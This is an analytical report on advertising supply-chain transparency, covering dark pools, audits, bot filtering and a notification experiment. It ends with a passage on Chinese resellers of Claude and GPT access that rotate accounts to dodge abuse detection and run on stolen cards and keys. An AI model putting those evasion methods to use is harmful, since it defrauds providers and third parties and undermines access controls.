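Misinformation sites with an ads.txt file had ads from twice as many brands, on average, as those without one. This is consistent with the buying rules that Google and others adopted, which favour sites with a file. But misinformation sites can publish a file as easily as newspapers can, so these rules benefit both.

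These sites did not always need to hide. In October 2021, the ad company RevContent openly listed 204 of them in its sellers.json. The standard worked as intended in this case, but only buyers who objected to the sites and checked the file could use it to avoid them.

### Why the later study found larger pools

In early 2023, Papadogiannakis and colleagues searched more than 7 million websites for ads.txt files. They found 456,971 files and identified 185,535 pools. They report that the average dark pool is larger "by a factor of 15" than the earlier study suggested. That factor refers to the size of pools, not how common dark pooling is, and comparing the two studies directly may not give the same ratio.

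| | Vekaria and colleagues | Papadogiannakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Websites searched | Top 100,000, plus 669 misinformation sites | Over 7 million |
| Accounts included | DIRECT and RESELLER | DIRECT only |
| Pools found | About 79,000 | 185,535 |
| Average sites per pool | 70 | 122 |
| Average in pools with a misinformation site | 412 | 2,975 |

The factor of 15 comes from the later study's data alone. Papadogiannakis and colleagues calculated the average size of pools containing a fake-news site twice, first using only the 100,000 most popular websites and then using the full crawl. The second average was 15 times the first. Compared with the earlier study, the later study's average pool size is about seven times as large for pools with a misinformation site and less than twice as large for all pools.

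Most of the increase between the two studies probably comes from crawling more websites. If an account appears on 50 popular sites and 5,000 obscure ones, a crawl of popular sites will record a pool of 50, while a larger crawl will find more of the sites that use the account. Average pool size levelled off once the researchers had included the top million sites, so an even larger crawl probably wouldn't change the result much.

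The choice of accounts has the opposite effect. Papadogiannakis and colleagues counted only DIRECT accounts, which the website's owner should control. They excluded RESELLER accounts because resellers are supposed to serve many unrelated sites. This probably helps explain why their average for the top 100,000 sites is only about 200, roughly half what Vekaria and colleagues found. The two teams also used different lists of misinformation sites and collected their data a year apart.

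The larger study has much less evidence about ownership. The researchers looked up domain registrations but could identify the organisation behind only 3,981 websites, because most owners hide their details. They still found almost 15,000 pools with more than one registered owner, which they treat as a lower limit. That may be right, given how many owners were hidden, but some of these pools may be legitimate, because two companies in the same group can register websites under different names.

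Their best evidence is the size of some pools. One DIRECT account on the Conversant exchange appeared in the ads.txt files of 42,412 websites. Nobody plausibly owns that many, and Conversant's sellers.json lists the account as belonging to an intermediary, the ad network 33Across. The websites' owners are unlikely to have agreed among themselves to label the account DIRECT. Papadogiannakis and colleagues think ad networks give their clients lines to paste into ads.txt and tell them to mark the accounts as DIRECT. A respectable publisher can end up in a dark pool this way without knowing it.

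The study relied on public files and did not check which accounts the pages used when they loaded, so it shows only how widely websites declare shared accounts. The 297 pools from the earlier study show that some misinformation sites used such accounts in live advertising.

### Ad networks posing as publishers

Some ad networks make a supply chain look shorter by registering with other networks as publishers. The recursive check stops when it reaches a PUBLISHER entry, so a buyer who finds one has no reason to look for the hundreds of websites that may be behind it.

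Papadogiannakis and colleagues call these companies hidden intermediaries. They looked for established ad networks that had named clients of their own and appeared as a PUBLISHER in one network's sellers.json but as an INTERMEDIARY in another's. They found 33 in March 2023 and 37 that October. In the most extreme case, 67 other networks listed Kiosked as a publisher. Nearly 1,500 websites listed one of its accounts, issued by Yahoo, as DIRECT.

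A few of these entries may be clerical errors, but the researchers also found 1,860 cases in which a network had registered as a publisher and then given the resulting ID to more than ten websites, which is hard to do by accident. They estimate that 146 client websites of hidden intermediaries could earn $5.3 million a year from ads. This figure is the sites' total ad income, not the amount advertisers lose because of the disguise.

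Buyers' own rules encourage resellers to register as publishers. Each reseller takes a fee, so buyers prefer short chains. *A Network Routing Approach to Supply Path Optimization in Programmatic Advertising* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) reports that some buyers block any offer that has passed through more than two intermediaries. A reseller that declares itself can therefore lose a sale to one that registers as a publisher.

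Exchanges could prevent this by checking who their sellers are, but some appear to check very little. The sellers.json file of the ad network AdYouLike had several PUBLISHER entries for facebook.com, under names such as "malik" and "aliana". Another network, Reklamstore, had more than 25 entries for youtube.com, many apparently registered by people with YouTube channels. A buyer who looked up these accounts would find the name and domain that the standard requires, but both would be whatever the seller had entered.

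### What a signature would prove

Bădică and Bădică describe the SupplyChain object as an "immutable" record of the route, but nothing in the object stops a company from changing an earlier node before passing it on. The public files make some changes detectable, since a false node still has to match real entries. They can't show whether the website or an earlier seller sent the offer in the form the buyer received.

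The IAB Tech Lab proposed ads.cert, a plan for signed offers, to solve this problem. In the original version, described in PPC Land's *Everything you need to know about Ads.cert*, a publisher's signature would let buyers confirm the source of an offer and detect changes to important details. The plan required websites and exchanges to adopt a new version of the protocol they use to exchange offers. The IAB had hoped companies would start using ads.cert in early 2019, but according to AdExchanger's *Ads.cert* (2020), an opinion column, it was still "sidelined" in the third quarter of 2020.

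A redesigned version, ads.cert 2.0, followed in 2021. IAB Tech Lab's *ads.cert Primer* (2022) explains how it works. Each company chooses an internet domain as its "call sign", publishes a public key there and keeps the matching private key secret. When two companies communicate, each combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both get the same secret number, which nobody else can calculate from the public keys.

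The sender calculates a short code from the secret number and the message, and sends the code with the message. The recipient repeats the calculation. If the result matches the code, the message came from someone who knew the secret, and nobody altered it on the way. This would give a buyer good evidence that a message came from the company that controls a particular call sign.

It would not be evidence that the company is honest. According to the primer, anyone can register a domain, publish a key and take part within minutes, so somebody else has to vet the business. A certification body could list call signs in its register so that buyers could match a signed message to a company it had audited.

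A signature would not solve the problem in the sports example either. The owner of sportsnews.example has agreed to share the account and would sign the low-quality site's offers. The low-quality site could also sign with its own key. Both signatures would be valid, and the buyer would still not know whether the two sites were related. If buyers refused unsigned offers, signing would help far more against a seller that used a publisher's name without permission or a reseller that changed the website's name in an offer.

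Because both companies know the secret, either could have produced the code. An outside advertiser or auditor therefore could not use the code alone to prove that a seller had made a false offer. The IAB Tech Lab chose this method partly because it needs less computing power than ordinary digital signatures, and partly to protect privacy and stop people from using the codes for other purposes.

The first part of ads.cert 2.0, Authenticated Connections, covers messages between servers, such as reports that an ad has been shown. This is especially useful in streamed television, where a server often inserts the ads and a fraudster can imitate that server. Authenticated Connections does not sign offers of ad space. The primer left the protection of offers to a second protocol, Authenticated Delivery, which was still at the planning stage in January 2022.

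That second protocol does not seem to have been released. A June 2026 copy of the IAB Tech Lab's standards list still gave Authenticated Connections, from January 2022, as the current version of ads.cert. There are no good figures for how many companies use it, but HUMAN Security, an anti-fraud company that supports the standard, describes adoption as slow. Unlike an ads.txt file, a signature is of little use until the companies on both ends of a connection have installed the software and buyers have started to insist on signatures.

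## Audits of advertising spending and the certification of vendors

Seller lists and chain records identify the companies that handle an ad slot but leave out what each company charged and whether a person saw the ad. To find out, advertisers' trade bodies have collected the companies' own records and tried to match them. Certification requires less of advertisers, who rely on an outside body to confirm that a vendor filters out fake traffic.

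### The first British audit

ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, hired the accounting firm PwC to trace its members' money to the websites where their ads ran. The *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) covers 15 advertisers, including Tesco, Unilever and HSBC, and 12 publishers, including the Guardian and News UK. All volunteered, and the advertisers paid for the work. The advertisers' eight agencies also took part, and PwC obtained data from five buying platforms and six supply-side platforms.

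PwC needed records from both sides of each sale. The buying platform logs the winning bid for an impression (a single showing of an ad), and the supply-side platform logs the money it received. If an auditor can match the two entries, their difference is the amount that went missing between the two platforms.

Getting the records took more than a year. Up to four companies had to approve the release of a single data set, and some intermediaries did not know what permission they needed. The files used different formats for dates and currencies, and different names for revenue. PwC found 267 million impressions that the 15 advertisers had bought from the 12 publishers, but could match only 31 million of them, or 12%.

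For the matched impressions, the average pound was divided like this:

| Recipient | Pence |
|---|---|
| Advertising agency | 7 |
| Buying platform | 8 |
| Other technology on the buyer's side, such as verification and data | 10 |
| Unaccounted for | 15 |
| Supply-side platform | 8 |
| Other technology on the seller's side | 1 |
| Publisher | 51 |

After the buyer's fees, 75p should have reached the supply-side platforms, but their records showed only 60p. The gap ranged from nothing on some routes to 86% of spending on others.

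PwC could not say where the 15p went. It might have included fees missing from the data, currency conversion, changes to the price after the auction, or resale between technology companies. Some of it might not have been missing, because PwC estimated some amounts where the data were incomplete. ISBA notes that the study did not address fraud, so the figure is not an estimate of it. An impression sold under the Guardian's name but shown elsewhere would not appear in the Guardian's records, so PwC could not have matched it.

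PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* describes the problems with data access and quality as more important than the missing 15% of spending, which got most of the press coverage. The 15 advertisers in the study used nearly 300 routes to reach 12 publishers, and PwC could not trace most of the impressions even with everyone's consent.

### Why the unexplained share fell

ISBA and PwC published a second audit in January 2023. According to AdExchanger's *Ad Tech Is Actually Doing Better On Programmatic Transparency, Per ISBA Report*, it covered 1.3 billion impressions from 11 advertisers over nine months. The Media Leader's *ISBA/PwC* gives the main results:

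| | 2020 audit | 2023 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions matched | 12% | 58% |
| Spending unaccounted for | 15% | 3% |

Better records probably explain most of the fall from 15% to 3%. Trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and publishers had worked with PwC on a standard way to collect data from the platforms (The Drum, 2023). Mi3's *ISBA study finds greater transparency* credits the improved matching to standardised data, easier access to detailed logs and clearer contracts. Several of PwC's possible explanations for the missing money in 2020 were gaps in the data. If a later auditor can see a previously hidden fee, the unexplained share falls even though the advertiser pays just as much.

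The market itself may also have improved somewhat. Clare O'Brien, ISBA's head of media, told The Drum that the better match rates reflected reforms some vendors had already made, and Mi3 reports that at least the largest publishers appeared to be getting a bigger share of the money. But the two audits covered different groups of advertisers, and neither could distinguish a change in the market from a change in the records. A fall in the total fees paid by the same advertisers would be better evidence that the market had improved.

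The second audit left 42% of impressions unmatched. Sam Tomlinson, who led the work at PwC, told The Media Leader that this was "no immediate cause for concern" and that he did not expect the unmatched impressions to look very different from the matched ones. He may be right, but an undeclared resale could be one reason an impression is hard to match. Private deals, in which a publisher offers its space to invited buyers, had a match rate above 70%, so the rate for open auctions must have been below the overall 58%.

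Critics quoted by Mi3, however, said that the industry still could not match 96% of impressions from end to end. The figures probably differ because the 58% appears to cover only ads on participating publishers' sites, while most of the advertisers' ads ran elsewhere. In the first audit, only 19% of impressions went to participating publishers, so the 31 million that PwC matched were about 2% of everything the advertisers had bought. On that basis, matching improved from about 2% to 4%. These lower figures are more useful to an advertiser who wants to know where the whole budget went.

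### The American study

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), ISBA's American counterpart, began a similar project in 2021. ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) reports that 67 companies wanted to take part, but only 21 overcame the legal and other obstacles to obtaining their data. Those 21 spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions, mostly between September 2022 and January 2023.

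Many intermediaries did not take part, including The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, which run three of the leading buying platforms. Google's ad exchange and PubMatic were among the sellers' platforms that declined or could not supply data in time. The ANA was still confident that its main findings were representative of the wider market.

That confidence is hard to justify when the participants at every stage were volunteers. The Drum noted that less scrupulous vendors were unlikely to sign up for the second British audit. The wider market is therefore probably worse than these studies suggest. The ANA's estimate that advertisers could save $22 billion a year is especially uncertain, because it applies findings from 21 companies to an $88 billion global market.

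The best-known result is that only 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying platform paid for impressions that met the ANA's standard. Another 29 cents went on fees, mainly to the platforms. The remaining 35 cents bought impressions that failed the standard for one of these reasons:

- A bot had loaded the ad.
- The ad did not appear on the screen in a way that counted as viewable.
- The verification company could not measure whether anyone had been able to see it.
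- The ad ran on a made-for-advertising site, meaning one that exists mainly to carry ads.

Bob Liodice, the ANA's chief executive, described the 36% as the share that "actually reaches" the intended audience. That description is too strong, because real people visit made-for-advertising sites and must have seen some of the ads that nobody could measure. The figure could also be too high, since it depends on verification companies recognising bots.

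The 36 cents is not comparable with the 51p in the first British audit, which was the money that reached publishers, whether or not anyone saw the ad. The closer figure in the ANA study is the 71 cents that remained after the platforms' fees, but the ANA started counting after the agency had taken its share.

The ANA also found that each advertiser's ads ran on an average of 44,000 websites and apps, with a range from 3,627 to 222,534, though some advertisers may have run several campaigns. The British average in 2020 was similar, at 40,524. No advertiser can inspect that many sites, and most were of little use, since 3,000 sites supplied 86% of the impressions. In a subset of the data, sites outside those 3,000 had twice the rate of invalid traffic found on the top 500. The ANA advised advertisers to choose 75 to 100 trusted sellers, which would still give them access to thousands of sites.

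Made-for-advertising sites accounted for 15% of spending and 21% of impressions. Private deals offered almost no protection, since 14% of the money spent through them also went to these sites.

### The quarterly benchmark

The ANA has since turned the study into a regular benchmark. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.1% of spending went to impressions that met the standard, a record according to ANA (2026). The share was 52.3% for the better-performing half of the advertisers and 31.1% for the other half.

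Progress has been uneven. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) puts the share at 36.3% in the last quarter of 2025, almost the same as in the original study, and at 43.3% in the first quarter of 2026. The number of advertisers supplying data rose from 35 to 66 between those two quarters, so some of the increase may be due to the change in participants.

Spending on made-for-advertising sites changed much more. These sites received 15% of spending in the original study, 0.4% to 0.6% during 2025, and 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Part of the fall is because the benchmark now includes much more connected television (TV watched over the internet), which accounted for 47.5% of spending that quarter and, according to the ANA, has no made-for-advertising activity. Without connected television, the share that quarter would be about 2%. This suggests that the participating advertisers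 have mostly stopped buying from sites classified this way. Other advertisers may not have done the same, because the participants volunteered for regular data on where their ads run.

Fraudulent or worthless sites also change faster than the lists that identify them. The ANA attributes part of the risk to "AI slop", low-quality pages mass-produced with AI. A study by the ANA and its data partner found that such pages may receive up to 2.4% of automated spending on the open web, according to Alliance for Audited Media's *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study*.

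In the first quarter of 2026, the benchmark listed 32,998 websites and apps for the better-performing half of advertisers and 67,049 for the rest. It no longer gives a simple average, so it is unclear whether the average campaign uses fewer than 44,000 sites today. The figures fit the ANA's advice to buy from a shorter list, but advertisers who keep short lists probably also manage their spending more carefully in other ways.

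Invalid traffic in the benchmark had fallen to 0.1% of spending by the second quarter of 2026. That figure depends on how well verification companies recognise bots, and much of the industry's certification also concerns bot recognition.

### What TAG certifies

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) certifies companies that buy, sell or measure online advertising. The ANA founded it together with trade bodies for advertising agencies and internet advertising companies. TAG was also the data partner for the ANA's study (TAG, 2023). The results were unflattering to the industry, but the ANA's advice to use certified companies and detailed log data favours services that TAG provides.

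TAG launched its Certified Against Fraud programme in 2016. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* reproduces the main rule, which requires a company to filter every paid transaction it handles for two kinds of invalid traffic. General invalid traffic is the kind that routine checks can catch, such as a bot that identifies itself as a bot or a visit from a data centre known for automated traffic. Sophisticated invalid traffic includes bots that imitate people, as Methbot's did, and takes much more analysis to detect.

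Another body, the Media Rating Council (MRC), writes standards for this filtering and accredits companies that meet them. Accounting firms carry out the annual audits, and the company seeking accreditation pays for them.

The seal is therefore evidence that a company has an approved filtering process, but it does not guarantee that the process will catch every bot or that the company will filter before the ad runs. Even perfect filtering would not reveal who owns a website, because a real person reading a site in a dark pool counts as valid traffic however misleading the site's seller ID is.

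### Ads shown to declared bots

Adalytics tested the filters in March 2025 with bots whose operators had no reason to hide them. It obtained records from HTTP Archive, URLScan.io and a company it did not name, all of which crawl the web for harmless purposes such as archiving pages or looking for security threats. The records covered more than seven years and two million websites.

Some of these bots identified themselves in the user agent, a line of text that identifies the visiting program to a website. The IAB Tech Lab keeps a list of known bots for advertising companies to check, and it recommends in its auction rules that exchanges reject such visits and that buyers not bid on them. The crawlers had saved the pages they visited, so Adalytics could look for ads and examine the code to see which companies had delivered them.

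It found ads from thousands of brands and public bodies, including Procter & Gamble, Pfizer, the US Army and the US Postal Service, going back to at least 2020. Google had delivered ads to declared bots running in Google's own data centres. Code in one US Navy ad referred to DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance service, so the Navy appears to have been using a product meant to prevent this.

Many of the platforms had publicly said that they screened for bots through HUMAN Security, which had exposed Methbot when the company was called White Ops. Adalytics also examined labels from a tool that Integral Ad Science sells to publishers. In this sample, the tool labelled declared bots as valid human traffic 17% of the time and undeclared bots 77% of the time. It sometimes labelled the same visit as both human and bot.

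These records are strong evidence that easily recognised bots got through, but they can't show how much of a typical advertiser's budget went to them. The three crawlers were not a representative sample of visitors, and the error rates apply only to the pages where Adalytics could see the labels. Adalytics also found publishers that consistently showed no ads to HTTP Archive's declared bot, which suggests that blocking such visits is practical.

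### The dispute over billing

DoubleVerify rejected the findings the day they appeared. Its *Statement on Adalytics’ GIVT Report* (2025) accuses Adalytics of manipulating data and using its reports to market its services. Adalytics works for advertisers and may gain business from such findings, and DoubleVerify has an interest in defending its product. Integral Ad Science also disputed the report, according to AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong*.

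In the more substantial part of its reply, DoubleVerify acknowledges that declared bots receive ads every day, but says it removes those impressions from the count its clients pay for, whether it detects the bot before or after the ad runs. It says it had correctly identified the bots in the two client examples that The Wall Street Journal discussed with it. According to Campaign Asia, DoubleVerify maintains that filtering simple bots after the bid follows both MRC and TAG standards. If so, a certified company can show ads to declared bots every day and still comply with both.

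Buyers may have expected the verification tools to block declared bots in real time. AdExchanger reports that one buyer did, because of how The Trade Desk's buying screen described the tools. The equivalent screens from Amazon and another platform, DeepIntent, included no promise of real-time blocking. The Trade Desk responded that it combines its own tools with its partners' technology.

It is still unclear whether advertisers paid for these impressions. The crawlers' records show that the ads loaded but, as AdExchanger's *Adalytics* notes, not who was billed. The company Adalytics says it had separately seen log files and invoices suggesting that some large advertisers had paid for ads shown to declared bots. DoubleVerify's general account of its process does not rule this out, because an error could have occurred in a particular case or the advertiser might have used another verification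 company.

An advertiser could answer the question for its own campaigns by matching the buying platform's log, the verification company's log and the final invoice, but few can do this. Of the 67 companies that wanted to join the ANA's study, 46 could not get the logs they needed.

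## An experiment in warning ad networks about shared accounts

Seller lists and audits help only advertisers who check them. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2026) took the more direct approach of emailing companies involved in dark pooling, where unrelated websites share a seller ID. Over nine months, they sent these emails and measured whether dark pooling declined. Vekaria and colleagues had noted in a 2022 study that the industry had no established channel for reporting such problems.

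### How the researchers found the pools

The researchers started with websites that earlier studies had linked to misinformation, phishing, piracy and similar problems, and kept 1,007 that still worked and carried ads. They downloaded the ads.txt files of these sites and of the million most popular websites. They then opened the sellers.json file of every ad network named in those files, and followed the networks' resellers until they found no new companies. They use "ad network" for both exchanges and supply-side platforms.

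The program flagged a seller ID as a dark pool if the sites listing it had different owners and at least one of those sites was a problem site. It flagged 26,100 dark pools at 962 ad networks. Some may have been openly run reseller accounts, which the definition does not exclude.

The researchers loaded the problem sites in an automated browser, as they had in 2022, to see which of these accounts were in use. They found about 1,300 dark pools in use, or 5% of the total, though they would have missed many others with only a few page loads.

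### Three rounds of emails

The researchers wrote to one type of company at a time.

| Round | Who qualified | Number | What the email reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishers among the 10,000 most popular sites that shared an ID with a problem site | About 1,700 | How many of the publisher's seller IDs problem sites were using |
| 2 | Ad networks with more than one dark pool | 644 | How many of the IDs it had issued, or held at other networks, problem sites were sharing |
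| 3 | Advertisers whose ads had appeared on problem sites through dark pools | 635 | How many problem sites had shown the company's ad |

In each round, the researchers randomly divided the companies into three equal groups. One received emails from the academics, another received emails branded by the campaign group Check My Ads, and the third, a control group, heard nothing until the study ended. About 430 of the 644 ad networks therefore received a warning.

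Each email included a report with up to 25 examples, an explanation of the cause and possible remedies. Advertisers also got screenshots of their ads on the problem sites and a recording of the page's network traffic. The wording was deliberately mild, with phrases such as "potentially unsafe websites". Recipients opened 79.5% of the emails, a higher rate than in earlier studies of this kind, probably because many ads.txt and sellers.json files include a contact address.

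The researchers emailed publishers, ad networks and advertisers in separate rounds, and counted the pools one to two weeks before each round and again four to five weeks after it. If they had emailed everyone at once, a publisher might have complained to an ad network that had just received its own warning, and it would have been unclear which email prompted a fix. Publishers came first because the researchers expected them to have the least influence. Beginning with advertisers, whose money pays for everything else, might have left few pools to study.

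This did not separate the groups completely. A publisher could contact its ad network after the second round started, and a warned network could pass the message to one in the control group. If control networks fixed pools because of such contact, the emails would look less effective than they were.

### What the 81.6% counts

Vekaria and colleagues report that 81.6% of notified ad networks fixed dark pools in their own network. The number actually counts something looser. For each notified company, they chose the control company with the most similar count before the emails went out, and then calculated:

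effect = (notified after − control after) − (notified before − control before)

Any negative result counted as a fix, however small. These invented examples show how the rule works:

| Dark pools at the notified network | Dark pools at its control | Effect | Counted as a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 8 | 10, then 9 | −1 | Yes |
| 10, then 10 | 10, then 12 | −2 | Yes |
| 10, then 8 | 10, then 7 | +1 | No |

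The second network counts as a fix even though it did nothing, and the third doesn't count even though it removed two pools. If the emails had no effect, either company in a pair would be equally likely to do better, so about half the pairs would count as fixes, or fewer if there were ties. The real results should therefore be compared with about half, not zero.

| Company notified | What the researchers counted | Pairs counted as fixes | Average effect, all pairs | Average effect, fixes only |
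|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Problem sites using the publisher's seller IDs | 54.0% | +2.9 | −30.2 |
| Ad networks | Dark pools on IDs the network had issued | 81.6% | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Ad networks | Dark pools on IDs that other networks had issued to it | 76.9% | +3.2 | −1.4 |
| Advertisers | Dark pools at the ad network that placed the ad | 72.6% | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The publishers' 54% is barely better than chance, but the ad networks' 81.6% is far above it, so many networks probably responded to the emails. They did not fix much, though, since an average of 0.7 fewer pools across about 430 networks comes to roughly 300 pools, or around 1% of the 26,100 in the study.

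On the other three measures, the average notified company did worse than its control. Among publishers, the 54% that improved had about 30 fewer problem sites on average, so the remaining 46% must have had about 42 more. Vekaria and colleagues attribute the large improvement to the size of the pools, since a publisher that gets a new ID escapes many problem sites at once. That may be true, but an average taken only over the pairs that improved would show an improvement even if the emails had no effect.

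The 76.9% figure has the same weakness. The researchers take it as evidence that ad networks persuaded their partners to fix pools. But the remaining 23% of pairs must have done worse by more than 18 pools each for the overall average to reach +3.2. The advertisers' figure is even harder to interpret because a warned advertiser and its control could have bought through the same ad network.

The matching may also have distorted the percentages. There were twice as many notified companies as controls, so each control was matched with two of them on average, and some may have been matched with many more. If one of those controls gained a few pools by chance, every company matched with it would seem to have improved. Since the researchers had assigned companies at random, they could have avoided this problem by comparing the whole groups. They also give no margins of error for the effects.

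### Academics and campaigners

Check My Ads is known for publicly naming companies that help fund sites it considers harmful. According to Vekaria and colleagues, it and the related campaign Sleeping Giants pressured 820 brands into blocking the right-wing news site Breitbart. An ad network might therefore have taken emails from Check My Ads as a threat of bad publicity.

Ad networks responded almost equally to emails from the campaigners and the academics, with 82.0% and 81.2% of pairs counted as fixes. Publishers responded slightly more to the campaigners, at 55.6% against 52.3%, the only statistically significant difference among the four measures. With four comparisons, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one will look statistically significant by chance, so the result is weak evidence that publishers fear Check My Ads. The experiment may also have understated the group's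 influence, because its emails came from a university server.

The average effect on ad networks' own pools, reported as +0.8 for the academics, looks wrong because it can't combine with the campaigners' −0.6 to give the −0.7 reported for both. The +0.8 is probably missing a minus sign, since −0.8 and −0.6 average exactly −0.7, and the combined figures for the other three measures are also averages of the two groups' figures. If +0.8 is correct, the emails had almost no average effect on ad networks.

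### What the recipients wrote back

About 1,500 recipients opened their email and 215 replied, but 147 of the replies were standard templates. The other 68 came from 40 publishers, 18 ad networks and 10 advertisers. Most were friendly, and 28 asked for more detail or clarification.

Thirteen recipients doubted the report, and about half of those asked what "problematic" meant. Nine questioned whether the email was genuine or declined to open the attachment, and some contacted the university's media office to check. According to *Turning the Tide on Dark Pools?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, several recipients who suspected phishing delayed making changes. One ad network admired the research but objected to Check My Ads' criticism of Fox News, one of the ad network's biggest publishers.

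Only four replies mentioned a lack of time, staff or knowledge, and in three the sender said a full fix was beyond their control. One small publisher had deleted the suspect lines from its ads.txt file but did not know how to contact the ad networks or the problem sites. Another had always added whatever lines its ad exchange supplied. This fits the suspicion of Papadogiannakis and colleagues that many publishers join dark pools by following instructions.

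### Whether a corrected file means corrected conduct

One ad network replied that its technical team had checked the report and found every site legitimate. Within hours, it added a note to its sellers.json file that it no longer worked with the misinformation site. The email clearly had an effect, but the note can't show whether the network stopped paying the site or just moved it to another account.

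A publisher could probably improve its result by deleting a line from its own ads.txt file, because the program looked for IDs that appeared in both sites' files. Even then, the problem site could keep using the ID. The deleted line might also have been harmless, since a site that only copies an ID earns nothing from it.

The researchers loaded the problem sites again after each round, but in their results they didn't separate the pools they saw in use from those they found only in files. Counting the ads that problem sites showed through shared accounts before and after the emails would give much better evidence of a change in conduct.

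Some of the pooling may have moved rather than stopped. The study counted pools at each company and did not follow individual sites, so it could have missed a site that lost one account and joined a pool elsewhere. An ad network could also have merged two dark pools into one, which would halve its count while it served the same sites. The increase in pools at partner networks is consistent with some sites moving there, but a few large changes unrelated to the emails could also explain it.

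We also don't know whether the fixes lasted, because the researchers took their final count within five weeks of each round. They may not have, since Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that The Publisher Desk, Freestar, Aditude and Next Millennium, all ad networks, were still registered elsewhere as publishers after earlier public criticism of that practice.

### Which party can act

Ad networks issue the seller IDs, so they can cancel or reassign them on their own, while publishers and advertisers have to ask a network to do it. Vekaria and colleagues think this is why ad networks responded best. The numbers have weaknesses, but this is still the most plausible explanation.

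Research on other security warnings also suggests that the sender and recipient matter. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews large campaigns that told people about known flaws in their websites or equipment. Researchers who emailed website owners and network operators usually got between 2% and 30% of the flaws fixed. When an internet provider warned its own customers in one study, 75% of those who received only an email fixed the problem, as did 87% of those it placed in a quarantine network, which restricts internet access. These figures count repairs, so they are not comparable with the 81.6%. The provider also had an advantage over outside researchers because it already dealt with the customers and could limit their service.

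A company that can fix a problem may still decide that it is someone else's responsibility. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 web hosting and web development companies. Most received security warnings routinely, and almost all would remove a phishing page or malware. But they generally did not fix the underlying flaw in a customer's website, because they considered it the customer's responsibility and the fees were too low to justify the work. Ad networks have a similar financial reason to leave dark pools alone, since breaking them up can reduce the income from the sites involved.

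Vekaria and colleagues suggest that the IAB Tech Lab, which already downloads the seller files every day, should detect dark pools and send the warnings itself. It would need contact details for hundreds of ad networks rather than millions of publishers and brands.

In the resale of AI models, the closest equivalent to an ad network is the company that issued the API key. If a homework app buys access through an aggregator, the aggregator can cancel the app's key. To stop the whole app, the model's operator needs the aggregator's help, unless it is willing to cut off all the aggregator's other customers too.

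## The market in resold Claude and GPT access in China

Transfer stations make their money by selling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in mainland China, where neither company allows people to use them. Like official aggregators, they issue API keys to their customers, but their owners have little reason to cancel a key at Anthropic's request. The fullest account is Qian's 2026 investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Parts of it rest on informal conversations, but much of the market is easy to observe because sellers advertise in public.

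### Who sells to whom

A programmer in China who wants to use Claude connects her software to the transfer station's server and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The server is outside China and forwards each request as its own, so she doesn't need an overseas credit card or a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from.

The transfer station buys much of what it needs. Qian describes account merchants who register or acquire Anthropic accounts in bulk, and other suppliers who provide foreign phone numbers, payment cards and network connections. Suppliers with more technical skill study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. The transfer station spreads requests across its accounts, replaces accounts before Anthropic flags them, and collects the money. Its customers include programmers, companies and app makers, as well as secondary resellers who buy access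 wholesale and sell it to individuals on the shopping site Taobao.

Most participants handle only one or two of these steps, so a Taobao seller may know nothing about where the accounts came from, and an account merchant doesn't need to know who will use them. The security company Team Cymru found signs of the same division of labour when it studied sub2api, a free program that many relays run. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the program's page on the code-sharing site GitHub lists 26 commercial sponsors. Of these, fifteen sell access to AI models through relays, seven sell connections through home internet addresses, and two sell AI accounts.

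The American publication The Information reported that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were selling access to Claude and other American models, according to 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column in ZDNet Korea. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes similar offices in the same district but links to the same report, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

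Transfer stations also break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register with the government and pass a security assessment. Most skip both steps without punishment, but Qian writes that the risk increases as the business grows. That gives sellers a reason to stay small, which may help explain why there are so many.

### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

Transfer stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, a customer pays about $14 for usage that would cost $100 from Anthropic. Qian puts the typical discount at 70% to 90% and mentions prices as low as 5% of the official rate. A transfer station that paid full price for access would lose about $86 on that sale, so these businesses must either get access for much less or make money in some other way.

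Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals", because a transfer station can profit from the same customer in three ways. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

| Source of profit | Documented | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap or stolen access | Resellers use stolen cards and API keys as well as discounts and free credit | How much of the supply is stolen |
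| Substituted models and extra tokens | Tests have caught some services substituting models | How many services do this, and whether they inflate token use on purpose |
| Sale of logged conversations | Anthropic reports that a Chinese AI company bought some | Whether most transfer stations sell them, and whether this is their main income |

Some of the cheap access breaks Anthropic's terms but doesn't involve stealing from anyone else. Qian lists free credit for new accounts, other people's unused allowances, discounts meant for companies and universities, and subscriptions divided among several users. A subscription has a flat monthly price, so a seller who keeps one in constant use pays much less for each token than someone billed by the token.

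Stolen access is cheaper still, because an account opened with a stolen credit card costs the transfer station almost nothing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes relays that run on stolen cards and on API keys belonging to legitimate companies. Simon Willison's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found resellers sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, so that those companies paid for strangers' use. Lenhard's main source was a Chinese forum thread, which is better evidence of what sellers discuss than of how often they do it.

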